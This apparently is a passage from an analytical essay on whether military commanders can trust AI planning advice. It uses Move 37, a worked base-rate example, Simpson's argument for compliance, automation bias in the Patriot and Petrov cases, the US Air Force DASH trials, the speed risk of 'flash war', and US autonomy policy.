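A planning system that wins wargames would still be wrong sometimes, and its users would have to notice when. Scharre contrasts Move 37 with a faulty Deep Blue move that shows how hard this can be. Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue moved a rook for no apparent reason. One of its designers later explained that a bug had made it pick a move at random, but Kasparov reportedly took the move for a sign of deep calculation. In Seoul, a commentator made the opposite mistake and took Move 37, a strong move, for an error.

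### How often a strange plan is a good one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations. Ten are brilliant, 40 are faulty, and the other 950 are sound plans that the staff might have produced themselves. The staff find 90% of the brilliant plans and 90% of the faulty ones bizarre, but none of the others.

| Kind of plan | Number | Bizarre to the staff |
|---|---|---|
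| Brilliant | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty | 40 | 36 |
| Ordinary and sound | 950 | 0 |

The staff would call 45 plans bizarre, and 9 of those, or one in five, would be brilliant. They couldn't use strangeness to tell the brilliant plans from the faulty ones. Another four faulty plans would look normal, so nobody would question them.

Whether one chance in five is worth taking depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that a strange plan is brilliant. Let G be what the commander gains over the staff's own plan if it is, and L what she loses if it is faulty. Following the advice pays on average when

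p × G > (1 − p) × L

If a plan has a 20% chance of working, the gain from success has to be more than four times the loss from failure to justify the risk. AlphaGo risked only a game of Go, but a commander might lose a battalion. If she is already facing defeat, she has less to lose, and a plan that would be reckless for the winning side may suit her. She can also reduce the possible loss by sending a small force first, though this warns the enemy.

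The other option is to raise p by checking the plan independently. If a check passes 80% of the brilliant plans and 20% of the faulty ones, about seven of each get through. A plan that passes is then as likely to be brilliant as faulty, so the gain only has to exceed the loss. A second system trained in the same simulation would be a poor check because it would tend to pass the same faulty plans.

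### Simpson's case for following the advice

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson goes further than Scharre and argues that commanders may be obliged to follow advice they do not understand. He calls a highly effective choice that experts would not have made "unpredictable brilliance". He thinks experts would probably have rejected Move 37 even if an AI had recommended it. Nobody in Seoul had to decide whether to accept the move, because the person sitting opposite Lee placed stones where AlphaGo chose.

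Simpson imagines an AI that recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in streets because enemy soldiers can get close to them. But the AI may have intelligence that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be nearby. It may also have calculated that only a tank has the speed and firepower to drive the enemy from the far side of town, where they are preparing positions that would block a crucial bridge. The plan makes sense once someone explains these reasons, much as Move 37 did, but the commander may never see them.

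From there, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of AI's advantage in war will come from plans like this one, because they can catch an enemy off balance.
2. Such a plan shifts risk among the commander's own troops. The tank crew is in more danger than under the usual plan, and the infantry are in less.
3. The commander cannot know beforehand whether the plan is riskier overall. She cannot know afterwards either, since nobody will see how the alternative would have gone.
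4. She can go only by the system's general reliability. Establishing that is mainly the job of the people who test the system and approve it for use.
5. Responsibility therefore moves from her to them, provided she uses the system as instructed.
6. Her duty is to achieve her objective at the least risk to her troops and to civilians. If the AI's plan does this better, and her military knows that it does, she has a duty to comply.

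Simpson applies the fifth step to ordinary recommendations too. A commander who isn't blamed for the machine's plans isn't praised for them either, so Simpson expects a "post-heroic era of warfare."

He defends the last step by comparing war with medicine. A patient may refuse a treatment that no doctor can explain, because the patient bears the risk. Soldiers have already agreed to let their superiors order them into danger, and in return their superiors must not expose them to more danger than the mission requires. So a commander must not choose a worse plan just because she understands it better.

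The weak point is the fourth step, because a system can be reliable in general and unreliable when it is surprising. In the invented example, 96% of all recommendations are sound, but 80% of the bizarre ones are faulty. A commander who complied because of the first figure would usually be following a faulty plan in the cases Simpson has in mind. The testers would need to give her a separate record for surprising plans. Since only 45 in every 1,000 recommendations are bizarre, they would need more than 2,000 recommendations to collect 100 bizarre ones.

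Simpson considers the objection that a commander would have trained with the system and would know its track record. He agrees that this would help. But exercises do not include the real enemy, who adapts once the fighting starts, so the commander will have to keep deciding whether to trust the system. This reply is convincing, but it also weakens his conclusion. The duty to comply holds only if the military knows that the machine's plan is better, and it often will not know this, because the enemy's adaptations keep making the track record out of date.

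### Trusting the machine too much

People can also trust a machine too readily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had identified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question the identification. By one count, 3 of Patriot's 12 engagements in that war involved friendly fire.

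Psychologists call uncritical trust in an automated system's output *automation bias*. Patriot's report would not have seemed bizarre to the crew, since their job was to shoot down missiles. They did roughly what Simpson asks of a commander: they acted on the output of a system that their army had tested and approved. Simpson could fairly answer that the institution was mostly to blame, but the airmen's only remaining protection was someone at the battery who was willing and able to doubt the machine.

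In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre tells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983, a new satellite system reported to Petrov that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The alarm was false, caused by sunlight on clouds. Petrov didn't know this, but he knew that new equipment often fails, and he thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He called radar operators, who saw nothing. Although he put the chance of a real attack at about even, he reported a malfunction.

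Petrov was able to judge the machine's output without understanding how it had gone wrong, because he had a second source of information and a few minutes to use it. A commander can copy part of his method by checking the facts a plan depends on, such as whether there really are no enemy infantry in the town. It is harder to check whether the plan will work, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. Scharre suggests having an AI argue that a nuclear warning is false. A staff could likewise ask a second system to argue against a strange plan.

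### Trials of AI planners

Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools against its own staff in experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, the AI tools produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI tools' plans would not have worked, and their errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force rated the tools about as accurate as people.

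The machines did better in the third experiment, in September 2025. They produced plans in less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the human ones.

The human figure is low partly because the organisers made the test hard for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Participants trained mostly in air operations had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put them under stress, and the data was unfamiliar. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted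 all of it for its software. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

Even so, the trials are good evidence that AI can quickly write competent plans. They offer little evidence that it can write brilliant plans an officer would not have thought of, because the figures measure only whether a plan would work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which sounds more like the work of a fast assistant than like Move 37.

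Nguyen also said her trust in the tools grew as she used them, and Henley reports the same of other participants. More trust is reasonable with a tool this good, but trust would also grow if people were developing automation bias. To check for that, the organisers would need to plant some faulty plans and see whether officers still caught them.

Follow-up trials have continued in 2026. After one in May, an air battle manager said his team could finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Advice like Move 37 is more likely on such problems, and evaluators will have more trouble judging whether it is good.

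Checking the solutions could become the slowest part of the work. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. Even if 97% were workable, about 180 would not be.

Commanders can restrict AI to narrow uses in which staff still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's command-and-control programs, favoured this approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. It sensibly protects against faulty plans, but it would also filter out many brilliant ones, because a plan like Move 37 is by definition not what the staff expected.

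### When there is no time to decide

The match was slow enough for Lee to spend fifteen minutes on his reply to Move 37, so the move can illustrate how opaque a machine's choices are but not how fast a war might become. Scharre treats speed as a separate danger and uses different evidence for it.

Scharre's main example is the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another faster than people could follow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing military systems escalate in a similar way. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody could pause a flash war, because no authority stands above both armies.

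Scharre expects drone swarms to fight in ways human armies do not. Armies have platoons, companies and battalions largely because one person cannot direct 10,000 soldiers individually. Software could coordinate 10,000 drones as a single force that attacks from several directions and adjusts as the enemy reacts. If both sides had such swarms, combat along a whole front might become too fast for people to manage. Some Chinese military writers call this point a "singularity". John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, call this kind of war "hyperwar".

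In Scharre's picture, people would then be like coaches on the sideline, able to change the general instructions but not to step in during play. Commanders would not review each plan, so they would have to set the machines' goals and limits in advance. That is also difficult. A soldier can make sense of an order to defend himself without starting a war, but Scharre is not confident that an AI system would understand the consequences as a person does.

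An army might hand over control to machines without wanting to. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

In 2023 Scharre thought such a loss of control was unlikely in the near or middle term. In the interview, he puts something like hyperwar 30 or 40 years away and expects cyberwar to change much sooner. He also expects more use of AI-generated courses of action in 15 to 20 years. That estimate already looks slow, since the Air Force was testing them in 2025, though testing is still far from routine use.

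Physical distance will still slow some things down. Scharre estimates that an exchange of missiles might last several hours and that even a lightning ground invasion would take days. Commanders have the least time in missile defence and cyberwar, where they mostly have to react quickly. They have more time when planning a campaign, where an idea like Move 37 would matter most. A staff planning an invasion can usually take an hour to ask why the AI recommends putting a tank in the town, unless the enemy is moving faster by following its own AI's advice without question.

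At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may move faster than people can authenticate its targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a later version of the policy Scharre helped to draft in 2012, requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officers often say that a human must stay "in the loop", approving each attack, but Scharre points out that official US policy does not require this.

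Human approval can also mean very little. Simpson imagines a sailor holding down a button to authorise a ship's gun that has to hit 1,000 drones in five seconds. The sailor is in the loop but cannot judge any individual shot, and Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to make her take the blame.

The directive covers only weapons, so a program that just recommends plans probably falls outside it, even if a commander relies heavily on the program. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring some planning software under the directive.

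A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego asked that month how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems, according to his office.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has approved rules that spell out what human judgement requires. The rules would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of how it selected targets. The ability to stop a system is of little help to an operator who cannot tell a brilliant plan from a faulty one. The records could help more if people had time to read them before the attack.

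The Pentagon wants to field such systems quickly. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he said would expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems in "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". The command needs approval from Congress and is due to start by October 2027 (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command also approved systems for use, it would take on much of the responsibility that Simpson removes from commanders, while under pressure to move fast.

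International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without producing a treaty. Those talks are about weapons that choose their own targets, and a commander who approves an AI's plan without understanding it would probably still count as a human in control.
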